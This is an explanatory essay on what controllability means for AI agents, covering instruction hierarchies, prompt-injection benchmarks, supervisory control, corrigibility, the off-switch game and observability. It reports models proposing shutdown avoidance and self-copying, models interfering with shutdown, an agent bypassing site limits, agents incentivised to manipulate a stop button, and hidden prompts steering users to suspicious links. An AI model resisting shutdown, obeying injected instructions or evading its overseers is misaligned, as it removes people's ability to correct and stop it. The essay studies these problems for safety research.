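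Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard that comes closer to meeting both conditions. A classifier checks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it stops the action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But it probably wouldn't have caught the police tip, because Claude's task was to use real web pages and filling in a form is not an escape.

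*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. This works at a control point outside the model, so it doesn't rely on Claude's cooperation. Its major drawback is that it affects harmless evaluations as much as risky ones, and it came far too late to stop the tip. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that access will stay off until the company is confident it can control its agents. In a case like the police tip, such control would require a person or program to see the completed form and be able to block it before Claude submits it.

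## Control by the right people and control by anyone

Reachability takes no account of who supplies the input, so a proof that a system is controllable doesn't show that it is safe.

### An adversary as the controller

*Taming AI Bots*, by Soatto and colleagues, warns that an adversary could steer a chatbot to any state. The warning rests on the paper's untested postulate and assumes that the adversary can find the right prompts. But a chatbot can be far from controllable in the paper's sense and still be dangerous, because an adversary may need only one harmful reply, not the ability to reach every meaning.

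Their remedy resembles obstacle avoidance in robotics, where a planner keeps a robot's path clear of walls. They divide meaningful sentences into tame and toxic ones, and a classifier scores each text from about 0 (tame) to about 1 (toxic). The adversary tries to reach toxic text in as few turns as possible. To resist, the designer gets a second input, v, alongside the user's input, u:

x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k), v(k)) + n(k)

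Here x(k) is the text after turn k, and n(k) is the randomness in choosing tokens. In practice, v could be a hidden reminder to "be nice". The designer is like the second person at the cart, who pushes against the first. Kalman's definition does not include these opposing pushes.

A filter that acts only once the text is toxic may act too late. Soatto and colleagues therefore suggest simulating how an unfinished reply might continue. If 30 of 100 simulated continuations turn toxic, the designer can intervene while the actual reply is still harmless. They also argue for training the classifier on toxic examples, because one trained only on harmless text will miss more attacks.

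Nobody has shown that this works on a real chatbot. The designer has to optimise against an adversary who is also optimising, and Soatto and colleagues don't expect a computationally tractable solution for today's systems without further assumptions. Their formula for penalising interventions is meant to discourage changes to harmless conversations, but it multiplies the size of each change by a factor that falls to zero when the text is harmless, so those changes carry no penalty.

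Even a perfect version would make the toxic region unreachable for everyone. That works for text nobody should produce, but not for a refund promise, which the manager should be able to send but a customer shouldn't be able to extract.

### Authorised and unauthorised steerability

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) distinguishes authorised steerability, the ability of builders and users to reliably get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, the ability of attackers to get behaviour the rules forbid.

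The experiment in the paper used 76 scenarios designed to elicit strategies useful for almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown, gaining privileges or copying itself, from a model. Safety researchers call the tendency towards such strategies instrumental convergence. Hoscilowicz added one of two short suffixes to each prompt. One told the model to prioritise completing its objective without interruption, and the other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar conduct. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each reply proposed or endorsed a power-seeking strategy.

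The models were versions of Qwen3, an open-weight family, with 4 billion or 30 billion weights. Base models are trained only to continue text, Instruct models are trained further to follow requests, and Thinking models are built for longer reasoning.

| Model | Power-seeking replies, first suffix | Power-seeking replies, second suffix | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 |
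| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 |

The 78.87-point gap is too large to be an accident of a small test, so a sentence or two can greatly change what this model writes. Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few points. The percentages for 30B Instruct match 58 and 2 replies out of 71, although the paper lists 76 scenarios and reports unusable replies only from Base models. If the total is 71, the model's advantage over 4B Instruct under the second suffix is a single reply.

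Every run included a suffix, so the gap doesn't show how the model behaves without one steering it in either direction. It also doesn't show what an agent would do in deployment, because the models only wrote replies and nobody tried to stop a running process. A model that writes that it would accept shutdown could still continue after a real stop signal.

The gap also doesn't separate authorised from unauthorised steerability, because the same experimenter supplied both suffixes by the same route. A model that proposed power-seeking whenever anyone asked, and never otherwise, would get the maximum gap of 100 points, while most firms would probably prefer a model that never proposed it, which would get zero. To test this distinction, a researcher could put the manager's restriction and a stranger's opposing request in the same context and see which the model follows.

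### The dilemma for open-weight models

Hoscilowicz describes a dilemma between safety and security. Overseers want a model that responds when they tell it to stop or refuse, but the same responsiveness helps an attacker who wants it to continue or comply. The problem is worst for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights can steer the model's activations directly or retrain it to remove its refusals.

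One proposed remedy, unlearning, tries to remove a dangerous ability, such as designing a biological weapon, from the weights. Another is to release weights that resist tampering, so that a little retraining either fails or ruins the model's other abilities. Both restrict legitimate users as well as attackers. Encryption could in principle let people run a model without being able to edit it, but it is still far too slow for large models. The only widely used solution is to keep the weights on the provider's servers and sell access, though attackers can still try prompts.

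The dilemma is less serious for stopping a model than for steering it. If the firm runs an open-weight model on its own computer, the manager can end the process even if the model responds badly to prompts. But the original developer loses the ability to intervene in other people's copies when it releases the weights. Everyone who downloads the model becomes the administrator of a copy, and the weights include no check on whether that person should be.

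### Ranking instructions by source

Developers usually add authority by training a model to rank its instructions by source. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls this ranking a core mechanism for keeping language-model systems controllable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, sets out these levels:

| Level | Where instructions come from | What can override them |
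|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's published rules and detailed policies | No message in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through its rules or a system message | Root rules and OpenAI's system messages |
| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model | Root and system instructions |
| User | The person using the application | Any higher level |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, such as avoiding swearing | Developers or users, even by implication |
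| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own messages | Ignored unless a higher level delegates authority |

When two messages at the same level of authority conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. For the mail agent, the firm's standing instructions have developer authority, the manager's chat messages have user authority, and an incoming email has none.

The ranking also settles disagreements where nobody means harm. In an example from *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), a developer tells a model to answer every message with a single haiku, and a user asks for three romantic ones to choose from. The correct response is one haiku, as the developer instructed.

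Researchers at OpenAI have written a similar ranking as a rule about sets. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and go through the sources in the order system, developer, user, tool. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of source i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

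Suppose the firm forbids refund promises, the manager asks for replies in French, and a customer's email demands a refund promise. To follow both the firm and the manager, the agent must reply in French without promising a refund. No such reply can meet the customer's demand, so the agent ignores the demand.

But the email might instead ask the agent to send a copy of its reply to an outside address. If no higher instruction forbids this, the agent should comply under the rule as written. The *Model Spec* is stricter, because it gives the email no authority even when no instructions conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) also treats tool results as information, except where authority has been delegated. A firm may tell its agent to obey an authenticated program that checks permissions, but an email containing the words "permission granted" doesn't have that program's authority.

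The stricter rule seems right for a mailbox that anyone can write to. But a ranking applies to channels rather than people, so a thief who gets into the manager's account writes with her authority. The firm also needs passwords and access controls outside the model. And the model can rank only the instructions in its context, so a ranking would not have helped Summer Yue if her instruction had dropped out of the context.

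### How well models keep the ranking

The best recent scores are close to 100 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a score of 99.99 per cent on tests in which users try to override higher-priority instructions. On tests with malicious instructions hidden in outside content, the score rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent.

An attacker can try more than once, though. If the failure rate is 0.21 per cent and attempts are independent, about 330 attempts, few enough to send by email, would give an even chance of at least one success. The tests use automated attacks from GPT-Red, a system that OpenAI also uses in training, so people using different methods may do better or worse.

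Guo and colleagues show how such training works. An attacking model writes a lower-priority message and revises it based on whether it made the other model break a rule. The other model then learns from the resulting conflicts, which a short program can grade. This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Against people who adapted their attacks, its score rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent.

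In this kind of training, a model can learn the shortcut of refusing anything that resembles a forbidden request. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one for a password that the instructions describe as not confidential. After training, the model handled all the test cases of this type correctly, compared with 79 per cent before, but its score for how well users like its replies fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.40.

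McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer compared 32 model configurations. They tested whether a system message's rule held when a user challenged it, and whether models ignored instructions hidden in tool results.

| Models | System rule held against user | Instruction in tool result ignored |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 configurations | 84.6% | 69.6% |
| Closed models, average | 88.7% | 79.3% |
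| Open-weight models, average | 78.6% | 55.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B (open-weight) | 60.4% | 5.4% |

Gemma's scores show that open-weight models can follow the ranking well, at least until someone retrains them. Results also depend on the kind of instruction. On average, models withheld details of another customer's support ticket in 86.8 per cent of the relevant tests, but ignored a hidden instruction to change the language of their reply in only 45.9 per cent. They obeyed a system rule against using any tools in 53.2 per cent, which suggests that a manager may not be able to pause an agent reliably by instruction.

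Warnings in the system message are an unreliable fix. A detailed warning about tool results raised Grok 4.20's score from 31.0 to 88.9 per cent, but Nova 2 Lite's only from 31.6 to 35.2.

These tests don't show why a model follows one source over another. A system message usually comes first, carries a special role marker and reads like a policy, and any of these could be the reason. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied them separately while keeping the wording of each instruction fixed. They collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models given conflicting instructions, such as instructions to use different capitalization styles.

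When an operator's instruction at the start conflicted with a later one, every Qwen model usually followed the later one. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which were trained on the ranking, followed the operator's instruction in most of the conflicts where they followed either one. When the task was to use a tool or write a file, every model followed the operator's instruction less often as a real system message than as a user message labelled as operator policy, by 6 to 49 percentage points. This is worrying because an attacker can type a label much more easily than send a system message. The manager might not notice, since Laddha and colleagues found that at most 2.92 per cent of replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged about it.

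*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also found no uniform ranking across eight models. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and some showed no preference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but activation steering raised its compliance with the system message from 13.2 to 53.0 per cent in a test of four conflicts. Anyone who can change a model's activations can therefore strengthen the system message's priority over the user, and could presumably weaken it too.

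### Adding authority to the definition

A definition of controllability that includes authority must specify who is permitted to control the system and require low reachability for everyone else. It must also specify which outcomes each group may reach, because customers should be able to get a delivery date from the mail agent but not a refund promise.

For a given outcome, let p be the probability that a permitted controller gets it with an ordinary request, and let q be the highest probability that anyone else can achieve with any input available to them. The definition requires p to be at least 1 − ε and q to be at most δ, where ε and δ are small tolerances. We can estimate p by sampling ordinary requests, but estimating q takes a determined search for attacks. Both conditions must also hold when the two sides act at once, so that the manager's ban on refunds still holds despite the customer's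 email.

An agent that refuses everything satisfies the limit on q but not the requirement on p, while an agent that obeys everyone does the reverse. ControlBench mostly tests the limit on q, using forbidden tasks. Controllability can also mean a model's control over its own written reasoning. Low controllability in this sense can reassure overseers who check that reasoning for misconduct.

Mathematics can't determine who belongs in the permitted set. The *Model Spec* ranks OpenAI above the firm and the firm above the person using its application. The firm and the user might each object to the party ranked above them. People who disagree about who should be in control can agree on every measurement of p and q and still disagree about whether the agent is controllable.

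## Reaching a state compared with stopping a system

Even if everyone at the firm agrees that the office manager may stop the mail agent, she still needs to know whether she is able to. She couldn't learn this from a proof that the agent is controllable in Kalman's sense, because reaching every state and stopping a system require different things of the input.

### Two definitions with their quantifiers

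Kalman's property, written out in full, is:

*for every* start x₀ and *every* target x₁, *there is* an input u that takes the system from x₀ to x₁ in finite time.

Stopping a system reliably requires something like this:

*There is* a signal s such that, for *every* operating state x₀ and *every* disturbance d, the system is in a safe state by the deadline T and stays in safe states afterwards.

The order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" changes what a statement means. "For every lock there is a key that opens it" is true of most buildings, but "there is a key that opens every lock" is true of few. Kalman's controller may use a different input for each pair of states. The manager needs a single input that stops the agent whatever it is doing, because she may not know what that is when she presses the button.

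Stopping a system is also harder than reaching a state because it must happen by a deadline, work despite interference, and last. It is easier in one respect, because any safe state will do. The two conditions in the ISO/IEC specification, that a system show its state and carry out instructions, do not specify most of these details.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) specifies such details for public authorities that need to stop work in large computing facilities. The specification includes a deadline, a follow-up interval during which the stop must hold, and a list of failure scenarios it must survive. The follow-up interval matters because many servers automatically restart a program that has ended, so a stop could meet the deadline and be undone seconds later.

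They also relax the order of the quantifiers, so that each failure scenario needs some independent way to stop the system, but not necessarily the same one. For example, the manager might be able to end the agent's process over the network or pull the plug in the server room. If the network fails, she can still pull the plug, and if the server room door jams, she can still use the network. Neither route works in both scenarios, so requiring a single route would rule out a fairly sensible arrangement. The relaxed version assumes that she knows which route to use. It also has to treat a network failure with a jammed door as a separate scenario, because being able to stop the system after either failure alone doesn't mean she can stop it after both.

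### Neither property implies the other

Suppose a faulty program sends x junk messages a minute, on average, and

x(t+1) = 1.1 · x(t) · (1 − u(t))

where the input u is either 0 or 1. With u = 0, the rate grows by 10 per cent at each step. With u = 1, it drops to zero and stays there, whatever the later inputs, because 1.1 times zero is zero. One signal therefore stops the program from every state in a single step. It would still do so if the growth factor varied unpredictably.

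But from a rate of 10, the system can reach only 10, 11, 12.1, 13.31 and so on, plus zero. Although it is easy to stop, it is far from controllable, because no input can bring the rate to 5 or move it away from zero.

Whether this stop works also depends on which disturbances the system faces. If something else adds up to 0.1 to the rate at each step, pressing the button once leaves a small rate that starts growing again. Holding the button down keeps the rate at or below 0.1. Emergency stop buttons on machines usually lock in the pressed position, which guards against this kind of regrowth.

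Conversely, the cart that responds to pushes is controllable, but no fixed series of pushes stops it from every state. A push that halts a cart moving at 5 leaves one moving at 2 rolling backwards at 3. A brake solves this by responding to the cart's actual velocity, so the person's signal only has to turn it on. Controllability can therefore help an engineer build a stop, at least for a linear system with known equations and nobody counteracting the control, but it doesn't show that anyone has built one.

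Reaching a state and stopping a system differ even more for language models. A model might write any sentence on request but run inside a program that calls it again after every reply and has no exit. The manager can get the model to write "I have stopped", but the program then sends it the next email. If the program instead checks a stop flag before each call, she can stop the system by setting the flag, even if the model can write only a few different sentences.

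If no input leads from an operating state to any safe state, no stop signal can work from there. Being able to reach a safe state is therefore necessary for stopping the system, but not sufficient.

### Notions from control theory that fit better

Null controllability, the condition in Kalman's 1960 paper, has zero as its only target, so the junk-mail program is null controllable. A system can have this property without a controller, as when a server empties its queue every minute. The definition still lets the input depend on the starting state and assumes that nobody interferes. Zero can also be a bad target, as it would be for the engine power of an aircraft at 10,000 metres.

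Engineers who care about safety often work with invariant sets instead. If f gives the next state, a set S is invariant under control when

*for every* state x in S *there is* an input u such that, *for every* disturbance d, f(x, u, d) is also in S.

Someone who starts inside such a set and chooses inputs well can stay inside it forever. The set is usually smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Suppose a car can slow down by 1 at each step and then moves forward by its new speed. From speed 4, it travels 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units before it stops. If a wall is 5 units ahead, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

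The procedure for finding the largest invariant set starts with all the states in which no harm has occurred. Each round removes every state from which, for every input, some disturbance can take the system outside the set at the next step. The procedure ends when there is nothing left to remove. The state with the car at speed 4 is removed in the third round. A stop button has to work from every state in which someone might press it, so it is useful only if people press it before the system leaves this set.

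A reachability game treats the disturbance as an opponent. The controller wins if it can force the system into a target set before the deadline, whatever the opponent does. Suppose the state is a number, the target is the range from −1 to 1, and the controller can change the number by up to 2 at each step. Without an opponent, the controller can get from 6 to the target in three steps. If an opponent can push back by 1 at each step, the controller needs five steps to guarantee reaching it. With a deadline of four steps, it can therefore win from 5 but not from 6. If the opponent can push back by 2, the controller can never guarantee reaching the target from outside it. All three versions are equally controllable by Kalman's definition.

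Whether a system can be stopped also depends on who moves first. Suppose a program can jump between two computers each minute, and the manager can cut the power to one of them. If she sees where the program is before she chooses, she can always stop it. If she has to choose first, the program can always be on the other computer. A stop signal fixed in advance must work even in this harder case, for instance by cutting the power to both computers.

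### Supervisory control of the mail agent

Software agents rarely come with equations that describe their behaviour, but they produce recognisable events, such as drafting or sending a message. Ramadge and Wonham began developing a theory for such systems in the 1980s and surveyed it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). Control engineers did not immediately welcome the theory. Wonham, Cai and Rudie recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018) that an anonymous reviewer said finite automata, the theory's basic models, "have no place in control engineering".

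In this theory, a supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them. Ramadge and Wonham call those events controllable and the rest uncontrollable. A breakdown, for example, is uncontrollable. A rule is a set K of permitted sequences of events, together with the beginnings of those sequences. They call K controllable if,

Whenever a sequence s is in K and an uncontrollable event e can follow s, s followed by e is also in K.

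This is another meaning of controllability, and it applies to a rule about the system's behaviour. A rule that is controllable in this sense closely resembles an invariant set, with histories in place of states. Ramadge and Wonham prove that, for nonempty K, a supervisor can enforce exactly the behaviour in K if and only if K is controllable in this sense.

Without the one-minute hold, the mail agent's events are "draft", "approve", "send" and "deliver". The supervisor, a program between the agent and the mail server, can block "send". Nobody can block "deliver", because the server passes on whatever it receives. The supervisor also can't block or force "approve", because that decision belongs to the manager. The firm's rule is that no message may be delivered before the manager approves it.

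The sequence "draft, send" satisfies the rule because nothing has been delivered yet. But "deliver" can come next, and "draft, send, deliver" breaks the rule, so the rule is not controllable. To fix this, the supervisor has to forbid "draft, send" and every sequence that begins with it. The remaining sequences, "draft, approve, send, deliver" and its beginnings, form a controllable set. Approval therefore has to come before "send", even though the original rule restricts only delivery.

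The repaired rule also forbids "draft, send, approve, deliver", even though the approval would have arrived in time. Ramadge and Wonham prove that every rule has a unique largest controllable part, so no supervisor could enforce the firm's rule while permitting more than the repaired rule does. If the server could hold each message until the manager approved it, a supervisor could block "deliver" and enforce the original rule unchanged.

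Disabling every blockable event would satisfy the firm's rule too, but the agent would never send anything. The theory therefore also requires the supervisor to be nonblocking, meaning that every permitted sequence can still lead to a finished task. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms connected by one-way doors. The supervisor can close all but one of the doors. The animals must never meet, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive solution is to shut the mouse in its starting room whenever the cat leaves its own, and to shut the cat in its starting room whenever the mouse leaves.

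These guarantees cover only the events in the model. If the agent can revise a draft after the manager approves it, the supervisor has to block "send" again after each revision, and a supervisor designed without a "revise" event would let the new text through. Adding detail quickly increases the number of states. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have about 10 million states. The model of the mail agent stays small because it leaves out the content of the messages, so the supervisor can ensure that the manager approved a message but not that her decision was right.

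The original theory is better suited to preventing events than to stopping a system. A supervisor disables events, and the system determines which of the remaining events happens. If the agent's program takes its "next step" by itself and nobody can block that event, no such supervisor can enforce the rule that no further step follows a press of the stop button.

Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, add events that a supervisor can force, pre-empting whatever else was about to happen. If "halt" is forcible, the supervisor can respond to the button by forcing a halt before the next step. They prove that a supervisor exists exactly when, after every permitted sequence, either the rule permits every uncontrollable event that can follow, or it permits some forcible event and no non-forcible ones. A supervisor may be able to force an event that it cannot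 block. One of their examples is landing a plane, which someone can order but nobody can put off forever.

This condition matches the quantifiers for stopping fairly well, because it covers every permitted history and every event that nobody can block. However, it doesn't include timing. The model assumes that "halt" occurs before the next step, and the firm would have to time the system to check that.

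### Agents with a reason to resist

So far, the list of things that a supervisor can block or force has been fixed, but an agent that pursues a goal might change it, for instance by deleting the code behind "halt" or starting a copy of itself elsewhere. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that a capable agent would have a reason to do so under almost any goal, because it can usually achieve more of the goal by continuing to run. In tests during 2025, some language models complied with nearly every request to shut down, while others often interfered with the shutdown mechanism.

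Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the problem.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

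"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a simple version of the shutdown problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button and maximises a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. The agent acts, the programmers choose whether to press the button, and the agent acts again. The utility function should make the agent shut down when they press the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause a press. It should also make the agent build only successors that obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should carry out its task.

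The obvious design is to reward the task if nobody presses the button and to reward shutting down if somebody does. The trouble is in setting the second reward. Suppose the task is worth 10 and there is a 50 per cent chance of a press. By giving up 1 unit of task value, the agent can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90. Its expected scores are then:

| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Makes a press less likely | Makes a press more likely |
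|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If the reward is too low, the agent gains by obstructing the button, and if it is too high, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by deliberately behaving badly. Only a reward close to the value of the task avoids both incentives, and that value changes with the agent's prospects.

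Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, developed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the agent's reward automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's expected score after a button press equals its expected score without one. They prove that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any of its expected score to change the chance of a press.

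But the agent won't give up anything to keep the shutdown button working either. If it writes software for construction machines, it has no reason to spend even a second making them respond to the button, because the adjustment compensates it for whatever it would lose in a shutdown.

The agent can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when a press would raise its score. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score from just watching the coin is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The adjustment then makes the score after a press 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm because it expects 10 instead of 5.

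Soares and colleagues don't favor adding penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button, because the agent would still have a reason to look for forms of influence that the penalties miss. They also point out that shutting down is hard to define. An agent constructing a building might endanger people nearby if all its machines stopped at once. Dismantling the building first could take days, during which part of the agent would have to keep running. Defining shutdown again requires choosing the safe states, a problem that the mathematics of utility functions doesn't solve.

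### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give the agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. The robot in their game wants whatever its user wants but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the user to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the user judges perfectly, she approves the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Because waiting has the highest expected value, the robot does best by leaving the switch alone.

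Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the user judges perfectly, waiting for the user's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. This is because the robot learns from the decision whether the plan is good.

The result is weaker if the user makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95 per cent sure of the plan, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it bypasses her if her error rate is above 5 per cent. In this simple version, the robot waits only if it thinks she is wrong less often than it would be. Bypassing the user is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool,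 where the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

But a robot that is wrongly 99 per cent sure that a terrible plan is good will ignore a user who errs 2 per cent of the time, just when she most needs the switch. The theorem concerns averages over what the robot believes, whereas a stop has to work from every operating state, including those in which the robot is badly mistaken.

Later work has varied the assumptions about the players. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers other kinds of belief and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the user's rationality is limited, the robot keeps its switch only if it is uncertain. The robot must also lose little or nothing by waiting. In the example with a perfect judge, it would act at once if asking reduced the payoff by more than 4.

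An assistant may avoid being switched off even by a perfectly rational user if each side knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is meant for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

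| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, since running the code is worth −1 to her on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff is then 1. The best policy is for the assistant to run old code without asking and ask only about new code. A user who is asked then knows the code is new, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So the assistant does better by sometimes running code without asking, even though the user never makes a mistake.

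If the assistant could say which code it had, it could ask every time and the user would always decide correctly, for an average of 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues show that an assistant that can tell the user everything it has observed can leave every decision to the user. But they also construct cases in which giving the user more information, or allowing only limited communication between the two, makes the assistant defer less.

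Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the user's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could find out by itself whether the plan was good, it could disable the switch, investigate, and also get 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has raised a related objection, called "fully updated deference", that once the robot has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) tries to explain this objection to a wider audience.

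That would be harmless if the robot had learned the right thing. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what causes that satisfaction. The agent is uncertain about the causes, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist being switched off, because the programmers' mistake was in what they told it to look for.

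Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference directly instead of relying on uncertainty. The agent has five separate scores, for waiting for approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to wait. The best policy in the one-round game is therefore always to wait, whatever each side knows. A 2026 version of the proof covers many rounds and agents that create other agents, with an upper limit on the probability of failure when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly.

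The proof seems to answer most of the objections to the off-switch game, but it assumes an agent that has these scores. In the one-round version with imperfect learning, the learned total has to be close to the intended one for every possible history. Nobody can check every history of a large language model, and a model trained to predict text and please users may have no such scores. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the user are independent. An agent that always waits for approval will still do harm on average if the person at the switch keeps approving bad plans.

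## Seeing a system's state and being able to act on it

The safety of an agent that waits for approval depends on the judgment of the person who approves its plans, and that person has to know what the plans are. Control theorists would ask whether the agent is observable. People who work on AI also use "observable" in several other senses, and it is easy to mistake evidence that a system is observable in one sense for evidence that it is observable in another.

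### What an observer can learn from the text

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* whether language models are observable and were, to their knowledge, the first to do so. They use "feelings", partly in jest, to mean internal processes that an observer can't detect from the output.

As in *Taming AI Bots*, the state is a sliding window of tokens. Suppose the window holds four tokens and the observer doesn't know the starting text. The model then writes "we open at nine". Those four tokens now fill the window, so the observer knows the current state. Liu and colleagues call this reconstructibility. In general, an observer who has seen the model write t tokens knows the last t tokens of the window, and knows the whole window once t reaches its length.

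Observability requires working out the starting state, which is harder because several different questions could have led to "we open at nine". In many linear systems, an observer who knows the current state can run the equations backwards to find the starting one. That doesn't work for a sliding window, because the window has dropped the oldest tokens. But an observer who sees the whole context from the start already knows the starting state, and Liu and colleagues conclude that an ordinary text model is observable in that case.

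This nearly trivial result implies that a model that passes only tokens from one step to the next has nowhere else to store hidden information between steps. Liu and colleagues consider the model's activations a better candidate for a "mental state" than the window, but anyone who has the text and the weights can recompute them. Liu and colleagues also prove that this can fail if the model feeds itself arbitrary vectors instead of tokens. Some research models reason this way, but nobody has confirmed it in a leading commercial model, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

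A more common way to lose observability is a hidden system prompt, which is text that a company places before the user's and doesn't show. Suppose the firm's mail agent has one of these two:

- "Answer customers politely."
- "Answer customers politely. If anyone mentions a lawyer, say that we never give refunds."

A customer asks when the shop opens, and under either prompt the agent replies, "We open at nine." The customer can't tell from this reply which state the agent is in. Mentioning a lawyer would reveal it, but she would have to think of doing so. Observability doesn't depend on the choice of input in a linear system, but it can depend heavily on that choice with a language model.

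If the second prompt instead told the agent to copy every message to an advertiser, there might be no question the customer could ask that would reveal it, because the customer sees only the replies. The office manager can read the whole context and would notice the difference immediately. Observability therefore depends on both the system and what a particular observer can measure.

Liu and colleagues tested this on two older models, GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, with 100 possible hidden prompts of one token each. After 100 tokens of output, as many as 35 per cent of the hidden prompts had produced identical text from GPT-2, and 20 per cent from Llama. This may be partly because a single token is a weak instruction. In another test on GPT-2, with 1,000 hidden prompts, an input optimised to tell them apart reduced the largest indistinguishable group to about 1 per cent, or ten prompts.

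Two prompts can produce the same output at first and still lead to different behaviour later. Liu and colleagues created a hidden prompt for Llama that left the first sentence of an answer unchanged and then directed the reader to a suspicious link. A user who checked only the first sentence would have found nothing wrong.

### Four meanings of observability

For the mail agent, observability could mean any of the following:

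- Kalman's property: the inputs and outputs determine the agent's state.
- Logging: the program keeps records from which engineers can find out what happened. This is the usual meaning in software engineering.
- Interpretability: researchers can tell what the model's activations represent.
- Understanding by an overseer: someone can tell what the agent is doing or about to do. AI safety researchers usually call this monitorability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines it in UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

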